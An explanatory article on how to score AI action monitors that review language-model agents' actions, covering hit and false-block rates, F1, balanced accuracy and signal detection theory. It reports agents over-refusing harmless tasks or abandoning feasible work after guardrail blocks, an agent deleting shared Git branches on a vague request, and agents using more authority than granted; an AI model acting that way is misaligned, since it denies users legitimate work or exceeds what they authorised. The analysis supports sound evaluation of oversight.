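# Scoring AI Overseers and Action Monitors for Both Missed Dangers and False Blocks

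## The four outcomes of reviewing an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. Software around the model gives it tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's payment system. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. Each step is an action, such as running a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer, for example to delete a folder), uploading a file or paying an invoice. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, single out messages, changed reservations and payments because these alter the world outside the conversation. Such an action can go through without a technical error and still break the operator's rules.

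Many actions of this kind are hard to undo, so companies that deploy agents often have an overseer review proposed actions before they are executed. The overseer may be a person who reads the request and clicks "approve", or an action monitor, an automated classifier that decides in the person's place.

A usable score for an overseer has to count both the dangerous actions it lets through and the harmless actions it stops. If the score counted only the dangerous actions stopped, an overseer that refused every request would do perfectly, even though the agent under it would get nothing done.

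### Where the overseer sits

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode in which the user has to approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides instead. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the order of the checks. Rules the user has written (always allow this command, always ask about that one) apply first. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder then go through without review, except in a few protected locations. The classifier reviews everything else, which is mostly shell commands and network traffic.

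OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine where it may edit certain folders and run local commands. Under OpenAI's *Auto-review*, actions inside the sandbox run without review, while requests to cross its boundary go to a separate reviewer agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 reached the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. The rates defined below refer only to the actions that reach an overseer.

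The overseer can allow the action, block it, or escalate it to a person. A block is seldom only a refusal. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can allow an action, block it, or return feedback so that the agent can correct it and try again. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail blocks the action permanently and sends a person an alert with the full history. Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex ends the agent's turn after three blocks in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

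Escalating an action to a person complicates the scoring a little because it only postpones the decision. Evaluators score the monitor and the person together by the person's final decision. The simplest way to score the monitor alone is to count each escalation as a block, since the action has not run, and to record separately how often the monitor interrupted someone.

### The outcome table

With escalation set aside, each reviewed action is either dangerous or harmless, and the overseer either blocks or allows it, so there are four possible outcomes.

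| | Dangerous action | Harmless, authorised action |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer blocks** | Hit | False block |
| **Overseer allows** | Miss | Correct allow |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of an action that an overseer should block, adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, which most developers use to track versions of their code, a branch is a separate line of work that can exist on the user's own machine, on a server shared with colleagues, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match them, and issued a command to delete them. An overseer that allowed this command would commit a miss, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

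The opposite error is a false positive, in which a safe action is blocked. Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode lists pushing to your own repositories as one of the most common examples. A repository is a project's store of code, and pushing sends new changes to the copy on a server. By default, the classifier trusts the folder in which the agent is working and the servers already linked to that folder's repository. If a developer's task involves a second repository belonging to the same company, the classifier may block an ordinary push because it has not yet been configured to trust the company's other repositories. Before version 2.1.203 of Claude Code, the classifier also blocked every direct push to the default branch, the main line of the project, even in the repository where the agent was working.

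Whoever builds the table has to label each action together with the user's request and the action's destination, because the text of a command isn't enough to determine its column. Anthropic treats a "force-push", which overwrites the history on the server, as unauthorised when the user has asked the agent to "clean up the repo", and as authorised when the user has asked it to "force-push this branch". So a block in the middle of an innocent task is an error only if the user had authorised the blocked action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also points out that the same push can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the code goes to the team's private repository or a public one.

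This dependence on context also explains many of the mistakes monitors make. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a monitor to judge an agent's run step by step and manually analyses all 575 of the monitor's mistakes on a group of benchmarks. Of the 307 false blocks, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and another 25.7% were cases in which the agent had safely handled something suspicious. In both kinds of case, the monitor reacted to how the situation looked. The 268 misses were more varied. To catch them, the monitor would have had to connect the user's intent, the authorisation, the tool's effect and the later consequences across several steps, because no single action looked bad by itself.

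A log of an overseer's decisions gives only the row totals of this table, which in OpenAI's snapshot are 7 refusals and 713 approvals. Calculating the miss rate also requires knowing how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous, which someone has to determine by labelling the actions independently of the overseer.

### The basic rates

Two rates describe how the overseer treats each column. The hit rate is the share of dangerous actions that it blocks, and the miss rate is the remainder:

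$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}, \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{misses}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}} = 1 - \text{hit rate}$$

The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks:

$$\text{false-block rate} = \frac{\text{false blocks}}{\text{false blocks} + \text{correct allows}}$$

These quantities often go by other names. The hit rate is called sensitivity in medicine and recall in machine learning. Anthropic calls the miss rate the "false-negative rate" and the false-block rate the "false positive rate". *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models that look for misbehaviour in other models' work, uses "Miss Rate" and "False Alarm Rate" with the same formulas. It calls for both because a miss can lead to harm, while a high rate of false alarms triggers needless interventions and can overwhelm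 the people downstream.

Three more quantities use both columns. Precision is the share of blocked actions that are dangerous. The base rate is the share of all reviewed actions that are dangerous. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false blocks}}, \qquad \text{base rate} = \frac{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}{\text{all reviewed actions}}$$

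$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits} + \text{correct allows}}{\text{all reviewed actions}}$$

### A thousand actions, ten of them dangerous

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 actions for review and 10 of them are dangerous, a base rate of 1%. Three overseers each review all 1,000. The first blocks everything, the second allows everything, and the third is a monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false-block rate of 5%. On average, the monitor blocks 9 of the 10 dangerous actions and 49.5 of the 990 harmless ones.

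| | Block-all | Allow-all | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Misses | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| False blocks | 990 | 0 | 49.5 |
| Correct allows | 0 | 990 | 940.5 |
| Hit rate | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| False-block rate | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Precision | 1% | undefined | 15.4% |
| Accuracy | 1% | 99% | 95% |

Block-all stops 100% of dangerous actions without examining any, so no overseer can score higher on that measure.

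Accuracy looks like the natural repair, since it counts correct decisions of both kinds, and it puts allow-all first with 99%. The monitor that catches nine dangers in ten comes out four points behind having no monitor at all. The arithmetic is simple. Starting from allow-all, every hit adds one correct decision and every false block takes one away, so a monitor gains accuracy only if its hits outnumber its false blocks. With 9 hits to its name, this one would have to make fewer than 9 false blocks among 990 harmless actions, a false-block rate below about 0.9%. For a base rate $b$, a hit rate $h$ and a false-block rate $f$, the condition is

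$$b\,h > (1-b)\,f$$

and the rarer the dangers, the harder it is to meet. Behind it lies an assumption that few operators would accept if someone put it to them plainly, namely that letting a dangerous action through is exactly as bad as holding up a harmless one.

Precision alone also fails, because an overseer that blocked only the most blatant danger in the thousand actions would score 100% while missing the other nine. Composite scores such as F1, which combines precision with the hit rate, avoid this problem but have others.

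Precision and accuracy also change with the share of dangerous actions, even when the overseer stays the same. If the same monitor reviews 1,000 actions, 500 of them dangerous, it makes 450 hits and 25 false blocks, and its precision rises from 15.4% to 94.7%. The hit rate and false-block rate don't change as long as the dangerous and harmless actions are of the same kind as before, so it is better to report these two rates, which together are the overseer's operating point. The operating point still mixes how well an overseer tells dangerous actions from harmless ones with how readily it blocks. But it makes both baselines easy to recognize, since block-all has 100% for both rates and allow-all has 0% for both, and an overseer is worth having only if it does something neither baseline can.

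### What a false block costs

Blocking a harmless command can disrupt an agent's work, though sometimes only slightly. Anthropic says a false block usually leads to a single retry, after which the agent mostly finds another way. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex recovers by itself from more than half of its refusals. In the snapshot, four of the seven refused actions led to a safer route, and the other three stopped the work until the user answered.

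But a detour helps only where one exists. Sankar and colleagues tested a guard in a read-only set-up, where agents could look things up but not change anything. Averaged over five models, the success rate of direct attacks, in which the instructions to the agent are themselves malicious, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. Completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, though it held steady in the telecom domain, where those tasks needed no changes to any record. These percentages count whole tasks and attacks rather than single actions, but the pattern is close to block-all for any action that writes, which the attack success rate alone would not reveal.

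Agents also give up too early. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested guardrails on a coding agent, and reviewers judged how the guardrails changed each run. They found that the guardrails made 129 runs safer and preserved all the harmless work in 100 of those. But 55 runs lost harmless work that the agent could still have done, mostly because it dropped feasible parts of the job after a guardrail intervened. I don't think this is a case against the guardrails, which did far more good than harm, but counting only the safety gains would have hidden the lost work.

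An agent that gives up can also make the overseer look more effective than it is. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of a simulated shop assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.8, with a monitor that checked each proposed change against the shop's policy. With the monitor, the assistant's average success on harmless tasks fell from 88.56% to 74.14%. It also passed the customer to human staff before the planned attack had begun in 19 conversations, compared with one without the monitor. Those conversations dropped out of the attack statistics, so part of the monitor's apparent safety gain came from the assistant quitting early.

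False blocks also interrupt people. In Claude Code, the twentieth block in a session brings back manual prompts. With the example monitor, which has a false-block rate of 5%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach that point after about 400 reviewed actions on average, and someone would then have to answer the prompts.

People who face enough interruptions find ways around them. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switch Codex to full access, which removes all sandbox enforcement, and others who grant standing permission for every command beginning with "python". Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. Those sessions run under allow-all, except for a short list of actions that still prompt the user.

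## Scores that reward blocking everything

Many published scores for agents and monitors use only the dangerous column of the outcome table, so blocking everything earns a perfect score. Others use both columns but combine them in ways that can still give blocking everything a fairly good score. It therefore helps to work out what blocking everything would score before reading the results.

### Refusal rate and attack success rate

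The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that an agent declines. It is a hit rate for whole requests, where the agent acts as its own overseer. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the attacker gets what they wanted. Block-all gets the best possible score on both, with a refusal rate of 100% and an attack success rate of 0%.

*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences for an agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One defence listed 14 categories of risk in the agent's instructions. It made the agent refuse 100% of harmful requests, more than any other defence, but also 88.1% of harmless ones. The problem is visible only because the paper tested harmless requests too. For a second benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, the paper reports only refusal rates. Its own method ranks first there on GPT-4o, refusing 62.05% of tasks that involve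 tools, but an agent that refused every task would have scored almost 38 points higher.

The guard of Sankar and colleagues, which prevented so much harmless work in the read-only test, blocked everything in some other fields. In travel, finance and legal tasks, the success rates of direct attacks and of harmless tasks both fell to 0.0%. Judged by those attacks alone, the guard therefore scores best in the fields where the agent completed no harmless tasks.

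An attack can also fail because the agent isn't capable enough to carry it out. AgentHarm, a widely used set of harmful multi-step tasks, measures how much of each task an agent completes. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed attempt therefore counts as safe, just as a refusal does.

Some benchmarks record whether the agent completed the task but leave this out of the main score. *BARC-Bench* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes for each attempt at a task: the agent completes it safely, defers to the user, or does something unsafe. But its headline score is the share of tasks in which none of five attempts contains a violation, so an agent that always deferred would score 100%.

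Most safety benchmarks for AI agents use one-sided scores of this kind. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) classified 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour published between April 2023 and March 2026. They found that 24 of the 40 (60%) measure only unsafe behaviour, not performance on harmless tasks. Another 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them in a single score, and one tests directly for unnecessary refusals. They conclude that most of these benchmarks can't distinguish a safe model from one that refuses everything. The 60% may be a little high, since Li and colleagues count AgentHarm among the 24 although it also includes harmless tasks, which Liu and colleagues used. Even so, no monitor can beat one that blocks everything on the headline score of a typical benchmark in this group.

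### F1 and the R-Judge audit

F1 is a common attempt to count both errors. It is the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{hit rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{hit rate}} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{hits}}{2 \cdot \text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false blocks}}$$

The F1 formula leaves out correct allows, so harmless actions affect the score only through false blocks. How much those false blocks affect it depends on how many harmless actions the test contains.

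The F1 of block-all follows in two steps. Its hit rate is 1, because it blocks every dangerous action. Its precision equals the base rate $b$, because it blocks all the actions and a share $b$ of them is dangerous. So

$$F_1(\text{block-all}) = \frac{2 \cdot b \cdot 1}{b + 1} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues calculated what a model would score on R-Judge by answering "unsafe" every time. R-Judge is a benchmark of stored records of agents at work. The model under test labels each record safe or unsafe, which is close to what an action monitor does. Of the 571 records in the current release, 301 (52.7%) are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Wang and colleagues also calculated balanced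 accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe records flagged and the share of safe records passed. Always answering "unsafe" gets 0.5 on that measure, which is no better than guessing.

The 21 models date from 2024 and 2025, so their ranking tells us little about current models. But the 0.690 comes from the F1 formula and the mix of records, not from any model. Statisticians knew about this property of F1 long before R-Judge existed.

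Two models with nearly equal F1 scores show the weakness. OpenAI's o3-mini wrongly flagged only 3% of the harmless records, the lowest share of any model, and caught a little over half of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, wrongly flagged 96% of the harmless records. Its balanced accuracy of 0.52 implies that it also flagged nearly all the unsafe ones, so its F1 is also about 0.70. If they were overseeing an agent, o3-mini would rarely interrupt harmless work but would miss many unsafe actions, while Llama-3.1-8B would let the agent do almost nothing.

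Researchers still rank monitors by this score. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own monitor with 19 other systems on six benchmarks, using the F1 for the "unsafe" label. On R-Judge, six of the nine open-source guard models scored below 0.690, so block-all would have outranked them if the mix of records was the same as in the audited release. Another benchmark, AgentHazard, contained only unsafe runs, so block-all would score 1 there, ahead of the winning monitor's 0.992. Jiang and colleagues note that AgentHazard can't assess false alarms, but it still makes up a sixth of the overall average they use to compare the systems.

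When dangers are rare, block-all scores close to zero by the same formula. In the earlier example, where ten of the thousand actions are dangerous, its F1 is 0.02/1.01, or about 0.02. The example monitor, with its hit rate of 90% and false-block rate of 5%, gets 0.26. That is thirteen times block-all's score in the example, but far below the 0.690 that block-all gets on R-Judge. If half of the thousand actions were dangerous, the same monitor would score 0.92. An F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the test's base rate and block-all's F1 on the same test.

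The table gives the scores of block-all at three base rates.

| Score of block-all | 1% dangerous | 52.7% dangerous (R-Judge) | 100% dangerous (AgentHazard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate or refusal rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1% | 52.7% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Accuracy rises with the base rate too, so it embarrasses block-all only on tests where dangers are rare.

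### Tests for unnecessary refusals

Researchers first saw this problem in chatbots that refused harmless questions because of the words in them. XSTest, a 2024 set of test prompts, includes both unsafe prompts and safe ones that superficially resemble them. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be a safe prompt of this kind. OR-Bench, from 2025, tests for the same kind of over-refusal.

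Wang and colleagues ran XSTest on their models, which refused 83% to 100% of the unsafe prompts and 0% to 60% of the safe ones. A benchmark with only unsafe prompts would miss most of the difference between the models.

XSTest is still used to test guard models, for example in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). But it contains only prompts, not the steps an agent takes afterward. Whether a deletion is acceptable may depend on a file that the agent opens five steps after the prompt.

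*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents with tools. It compares authorised tasks that look risky with unauthorised tasks that look routine. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both acted safely on 99.5% of the unauthorised tasks, but GPT-5.5 completed 28.7% of the authorised ones, while Kimi K3 completed 58.7%. The safety score alone would not show this difference. A low completion rate can reflect a lack of skill as well as over-refusal, so Yang and colleagues define over-refusal separately.

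The paper also reports a "utility" score that, despite its name, can reward refusal. The score covers all four types of task, and on the two harmful types a safe refusal can count as correct handling. Half of the tasks are harmful, so an agent that refused everything could score about 50%, close to the 52.0% that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got.

### Scores on which block-all fails

The simplest fix is to publish the rates of both missed dangers and false blocks, which exposes a monitor that blocks everything. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks on which an agent should act with tasks on which it should hold back, so one test measures both errors. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) separates correct refusals from unnecessary ones, using a language model as the judge when fixed policy and authorisation checks are inconclusive.

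Measuring missed dangers and false blocks separately doesn't always produce a ranking. If one monitor catches more dangers and another makes fewer false blocks, a buyer has to weigh the two differences against each other, which is why people keep looking for a single number.

Balanced accuracy gives the two rates equal weight. With hit rate $h$ and false-block rate $f$, it is

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{h + (1 - f)}{2}$$

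Block-all and allow-all overseers both score 0.5. So does an overseer that blocks at random, however often it blocks, because its hit rate and false-block rate are equal. As long as those two rates stay fixed, the score doesn't change with the base rate, so the example monitor scores 0.925 whether 1% or 50% of the actions are dangerous.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, use a harmonic mean instead. They let $B$ be the agent's score on harmless tasks and $H$ its score on harmful ones, both between 0 and 1, and define a helpfulness–safety score:

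$$HS = \frac{2 \cdot B \cdot (1 - H)}{B + (1 - H)}$$

Block-all completes no harmless tasks, so $B$ is 0 and the score is 0, however much harm it avoids. The harmonic mean is stricter than balanced accuracy here, because a perfect result on one measure can't offset a zero on the other. It is also a little arbitrary. If the same formula is applied to an overseer's hit rate and the share of harmless actions it allows, an overseer that blocks half of all actions at random gets 0.5 and block-all gets 0, although neither looks at the actions.

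A guard that allows everything doesn't necessarily get 0 on this score, because the agent may refuse harmful tasks by itself. Sun and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the agent, and it scored 80.31 (after multiplying by 100) without any guard and 79.73 with theirs. The score with the guard would seem impressive without the agent's own score for comparison.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, go further and subtract explicit penalties for errors. Their score, GuardedJoint, uses two percentages. AMR is the share of malicious calls that the overseer accepts, which is the miss rate. RNR is the share of normal calls that it rejects, which is the false-block rate. They start from balanced accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100, subtract 1.5 points for each point of AMR and one point for each point of RNR, and set negative results to zero. Since balanced accuracy already loses half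 a point for each point of either error, the total comes to

$$\text{GuardedJoint} = \max(0,\; 100 - 2 \cdot \text{AMR} - 1.5 \cdot \text{RNR})$$

Block-all accepts no malicious calls (an AMR of 0) and rejects every normal one (an RNR of 100). The formula gives 100 − 0 − 150 = −50, which becomes 0. The best version of the monitor that Yan and colleagues built uses the small language model Mistral-7B. It accepted 4.2% of malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of normal ones, so its score is 100 − 8.4 − 7.5 = 84.1.

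| Overseer | AMR | RNR | Before the floor at zero | GuardedJoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-all | 0 | 100 | −50 | 0 |
| Allow-all | 100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Example monitor | 10 | 5 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Yan and colleagues' monitor (Mistral-7B) | 4.2 | 5.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

The published figure for the last row is 84.2, because Yan and colleagues average the score over five parts of their data. Scores on the individual parts ranged from 60.8 to 100, so a difference of a few points between two monitors on this test may mean nothing.

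### What a single number hides

All three repairs stop rewarding block-all, but they lead to different conclusions about real systems. The following table shows them applied to the GPT-4o results of Liu and colleagues. Llama Guard is a safety classifier from Meta, and A-Mem is a memory system that Liu and colleagues adapted for comparison.

| Defence | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Balanced accuracy | GuardedJoint | Helpfulness–safety score |
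|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks | 100% | 88.1% | 0.56 | 0 | 21.6 |
| Llama Guard | 95.5% | 29.0% | 0.83 | 47.5 | 68.0 |
| SafeHarbor | 93.2% | 25.0% | 0.84 | 48.9 | 75.8 |
| A-Mem | 86.9% | 9.1% | 0.89 | 60.2 | 72.6 |

The list of risks does best at refusing harmful requests. A-Mem scores highest on balanced accuracy and GuardedJoint, while SafeHarbor scores highest on the helpfulness–safety score, which measures the quality of the agent's work as well as its refusals. Liu and colleagues write that SafeHarbor consistently achieves the best balance. That is true by one reasonable definition of balance but false by two others, which readers can discover only because the paper reports the separate rates.

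Overseers with very different error rates can also get similar scores. One version of the monitor that Yan and colleagues built misses 9.6% of malicious calls, rejects 10.6% of normal ones and scores 64.9. Another misses 4.6%, rejects 18.8% and scores 62.6. The second may well be the better choice for an agent that pays invoices, because it misses fewer than half as many malicious calls, but it probably isn't for an agent that tidies up test files.

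A GuardedJoint score of 0, the bottom of the scale, does not show whether a monitor allows too much or blocks too much. A simple keyword filter that accepted 93.3% of malicious calls and rejected 1.5% of normal ones scores 0. So does GPT-5.4 as a judge, which accepted 22.2% of malicious calls and rejected 80.4% of normal ones. The filter allows nearly everything and the judge is much closer to blocking everything, so they would need opposite fixes.

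Yan and colleagues call their penalty of 1.5 an assumption about the consequences of errors in deployment, and they recalculated the scores with values from 0.5 to 3. They describe the ranking of their monitors as stable. The Mistral version does stay first throughout, but at the highest penalty the second and third versions swap places, as do the fourth and fifth. The score gaps between the versions that swap are small compared with the variation between parts of the data, so the swaps mainly show that close rankings depend on the penalty chosen.

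Balanced accuracy also weights the two kinds of error, though implicitly. Among the thousand actions with ten dangers, one miss lowers the hit rate by 1/10, while one false block raises the false-block rate by only 1/990, so a miss counts as much as 99 false blocks. If half of the actions were dangerous, a miss would count as much as one false block. The proportion of dangerous actions in the test set therefore determines the weighting, when it should depend on how much each error harms the operator.

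### Actions with too much authority

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, object to scoring agents by whether they refuse or comply. Such a score depends only on whether the request was malicious and whether the agent refused it. Suppose a user asks each of two agents to clear out one folder. The first uses a tool limited to that folder, and the second uses a tool with power over the entire account. Both get full marks for complying with a harmless request, although the second used far more authority than the user had granted.

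Li and Zhao argue that agents usually go wrong in this way. They cite an earlier study in which models held back in fewer than 1.5% of cases and otherwise tended to err towards more authority. They propose three separate scores instead of one: competence (whether the agent did the task), restraint (whether it stayed within its authority), and resistance (whether it ignored instructions planted by an attacker).

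The objection is correct for any test that labels whole requests, and many of the refusal rates above come from such tests. It applies less to the outcome table for overseers, which labels single actions according to what the user authorised. An evaluator can label the call to the account-wide tool dangerous, and an overseer that allows it then scores a miss. The formula for the hit rate stays the same, but the evaluator has to put the effort into labelling the actions.

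But a table with two decisions still scores this case badly. Blocking the account-wide call counts as a hit even if the user never gets the folder cleared. An overseer that sends the agent back to find a narrower tool should get more credit than one that ends the task, but both get the same score.

Scoring partial outcomes partly fixes this. The guard of Sun and colleagues can let a plan proceed, refuse it, or ask the agent to revise it. Many of their test cases combine a legitimate request with a planted malicious instruction, so they can check in the same case whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task. With the malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output and the open model Qwen3-32B as the agent, an existing guard held attack success to 4.24%, but the agent refused in 94.63% of cases and completed the user's task in only 0.59%. Judged on attack success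 alone, their own guard was slightly worse, at 6.05%, but with it the agent completed 61.59% of the tasks.

The same experiments cast doubt on another of Li and Zhao's claims, that the trade-off between safety and usefulness is an artefact of the refuse-or-comply score. Sun and colleagues also placed malicious instructions in the user's request itself and averaged the results over four agents. Before they trained their guard to ask for revisions, 5.56% of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 26.30% of the tasks. After training, 13.04% of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 64.52% of the tasks. The exchange looks much better when both rates are measured than it would with a refusal rate, but the trained guard did let more attacks through.

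Partial outcomes also distinguish calls that a monitor delays from calls it stops for good. Hashemi Rad and colleagues examined the 374 calls that one monitor, Policy-Guard, blocked in 1,242 harmless conversations. The user's task hadn't authorised 52 of them, so those blocks were correct. The other 322 were authorised and would all be false blocks in a plain count. But Policy-Guard let 175 of these through once the agent had completed a step such as getting explicit confirmation. The remaining 147 never went through. They occurred in 101 conversations, and the task failed in 100 of these.

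Partial outcomes can't establish how restrained an agent should be. An agent that finishes the user's task and resists every planted instruction will pass both of the measures that Sun and colleagues use, even if it used a tool with more power than it needed. To catch this, someone has to specify how much authority the user granted, which is manageable for "clear out this folder" but much harder for "sort out my email". Li and Zhao list specifying authority for open-ended tasks first among the problems they leave open.

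## Separating the ability to tell actions apart from the readiness to block

Suppose a company updates its action monitor and the hit rate rises from 84% to 98%. The new version may be better at recognising danger, or it may block more of everything. If the false-block rate also rose, from 16% to 50%, it isn't obvious whether the monitor got better, got worse or stayed the same.

Signal detection theory grew out of 1950s research on picking out signals in noisy communication channels, and researchers have since applied it to airport baggage screeners and doctors reading scans. It describes an overseer with two numbers. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), measures how well the overseer tells dangerous actions from harmless ones. The criterion, or c, measures how much evidence of danger the overseer needs before it blocks an action. By these measures, the company's update changed only the criterion.

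### Evidence and a cut-off

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the idea with someone on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps, sees a vague outline, and has to decide whether a person is coming. The theory assumes that the clues combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence. That number is higher on average when a person is coming, but it varies from one occasion to the next.

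An action monitor has a similar problem, because a harmless clean-up can look alarming and a leak can look like an ordinary upload. A plot of the evidence of danger for many harmless and many dangerous actions would show two overlapping humps, with the dangerous hump further to the right. The monitor blocks every action whose evidence exceeds a cut-off. Moving the cut-off to the left turns some misses into hits, but also turns some correct allows into false blocks. Reducing both errors at once requires moving the humps further apart.

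The standard version of the theory assumes that both humps are bell curves with the same standard deviation. About two thirds of the cases in each hump lie within one standard deviation of its mean. Sensitivity is the number of standard deviations between the two means. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the means, also in standard deviations. An overseer with a c of 0 is neutral, one with a negative c blocks readily, and one with a positive c blocks only on strong evidence.

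The hit rate and the false-block rate are enough to calculate both numbers, even for a human reviewer or a monitor that answers only "block" or "allow", where nobody can see the humps. The calculation uses a function z(p), which gives the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the cases lies. Half the cases lie below the mean, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lie below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(98%) is roughly 2. Percentages under 50% give negative values, so z(16%) is about −1.

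Take a monitor with a hit rate of 84% and a false-block rate of 16%. It allows 16% of dangerous actions, so its cut-off must lie one standard deviation below the dangerous mean. It allows 84% of harmless actions, so the cut-off must also lie one standard deviation above the harmless mean. The means are therefore two standard deviations apart, with the cut-off halfway between them. In general,

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-block rate})$$

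$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-block rate})\,]$$

Published values of c are not always comparable, because some texts measure it from a different starting point. Landy measures it from the mean of the "no signal" hump, which would give this neutral monitor a c of 1 instead of 0.

### Three monitors with the same sensitivity

The following monitors all have a d′ of 2. The last two columns apply each monitor's rates to the earlier example of 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous.

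| Monitor | c | Hit rate | False-block rate | Balanced accuracy | Hits (of 10) | False blocks (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 84% | 16% | 0.84 | 8.4 | 157 |
| Ready to block | −1 | 98% | 50% | 0.74 | 9.8 | 495 |
| Reluctant to block | 1 | 50% | 2% | 0.74 | 5.0 | 23 |

The second monitor would block half of the agent's harmless actions, while the third would hardly ever interrupt but would miss half of the dangerous actions. Yet all three could be the same monitor with different cut-offs. They tell the actions apart equally well, but the neutral version scores ten points higher on balanced accuracy. I wouldn't call this a fault in balanced accuracy, since users are affected by the errors an overseer makes, not by its d′ itself. But it does mean that a gain in balanced accuracy may come from a better cut-off alone.

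Differences this large occur in practice. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then checked what they did. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a d′ of 3.29, against 2.40 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But only 80.0% of Llama's predictions were right, against 88.9% for GPT-5.2, because it predicted refusal far too readily (c = −0.86). Llama mostly needed a different cut-off, but someone who saw only the accuracy would conclude that it was worse at the task.

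### ROC curves and the area under them

A receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, shows what an overseer could do at every possible cut-off. The horizontal axis is the false-block rate and the vertical axis is the hit rate. For the equal-width bell curves above, the formula is

$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi\,[\,z(\text{false-block rate}) + d'\,]$$

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position back into a percentage. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the overseer allows everything, to the top right corner, where it blocks everything. With a d′ of 2, it rises steeply at first, passing through the reluctant monitor (2% false blocks, 50% hits) and the neutral one (16%, 84%), and then flattens out towards the ready one (50%, 98%). A higher d′ pushes the whole curve towards the top left corner, where an overseer would catch every danger and make no false blocks. Blocking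 at random gives a d′ of 0 and a straight diagonal.

If a monitor gives each action a risk score, an evaluator can trace the monitor's curve by trying many cut-offs on the same test. A monitor that answers only "block" or "allow" gives a single point. To get more points from people, Landy describes asking them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and treating each boundary between ratings as a cut-off, which gives four points from one round of testing.

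The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number. It is the probability that the overseer finds more evidence of danger in a randomly chosen dangerous action than in a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92.

All three monitors in the table therefore have an AUROC of 0.92, including the one that blocks half of all harmless actions. A vendor who advertises this figure describes the curve but omits the monitor's position on it, which determines how many errors the customer gets.

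The monitor with the higher AUROC does not always do better at the cut-off a customer needs. A monitor's scores may vary much more for dangerous actions than for harmless ones, because some dangerous actions are blatant and others look innocent. If the bell curve of dangerous scores is twice as wide as the harmless one, and its mean is 3.16 harmless standard deviations higher, this uneven monitor also has an AUROC of 0.92.

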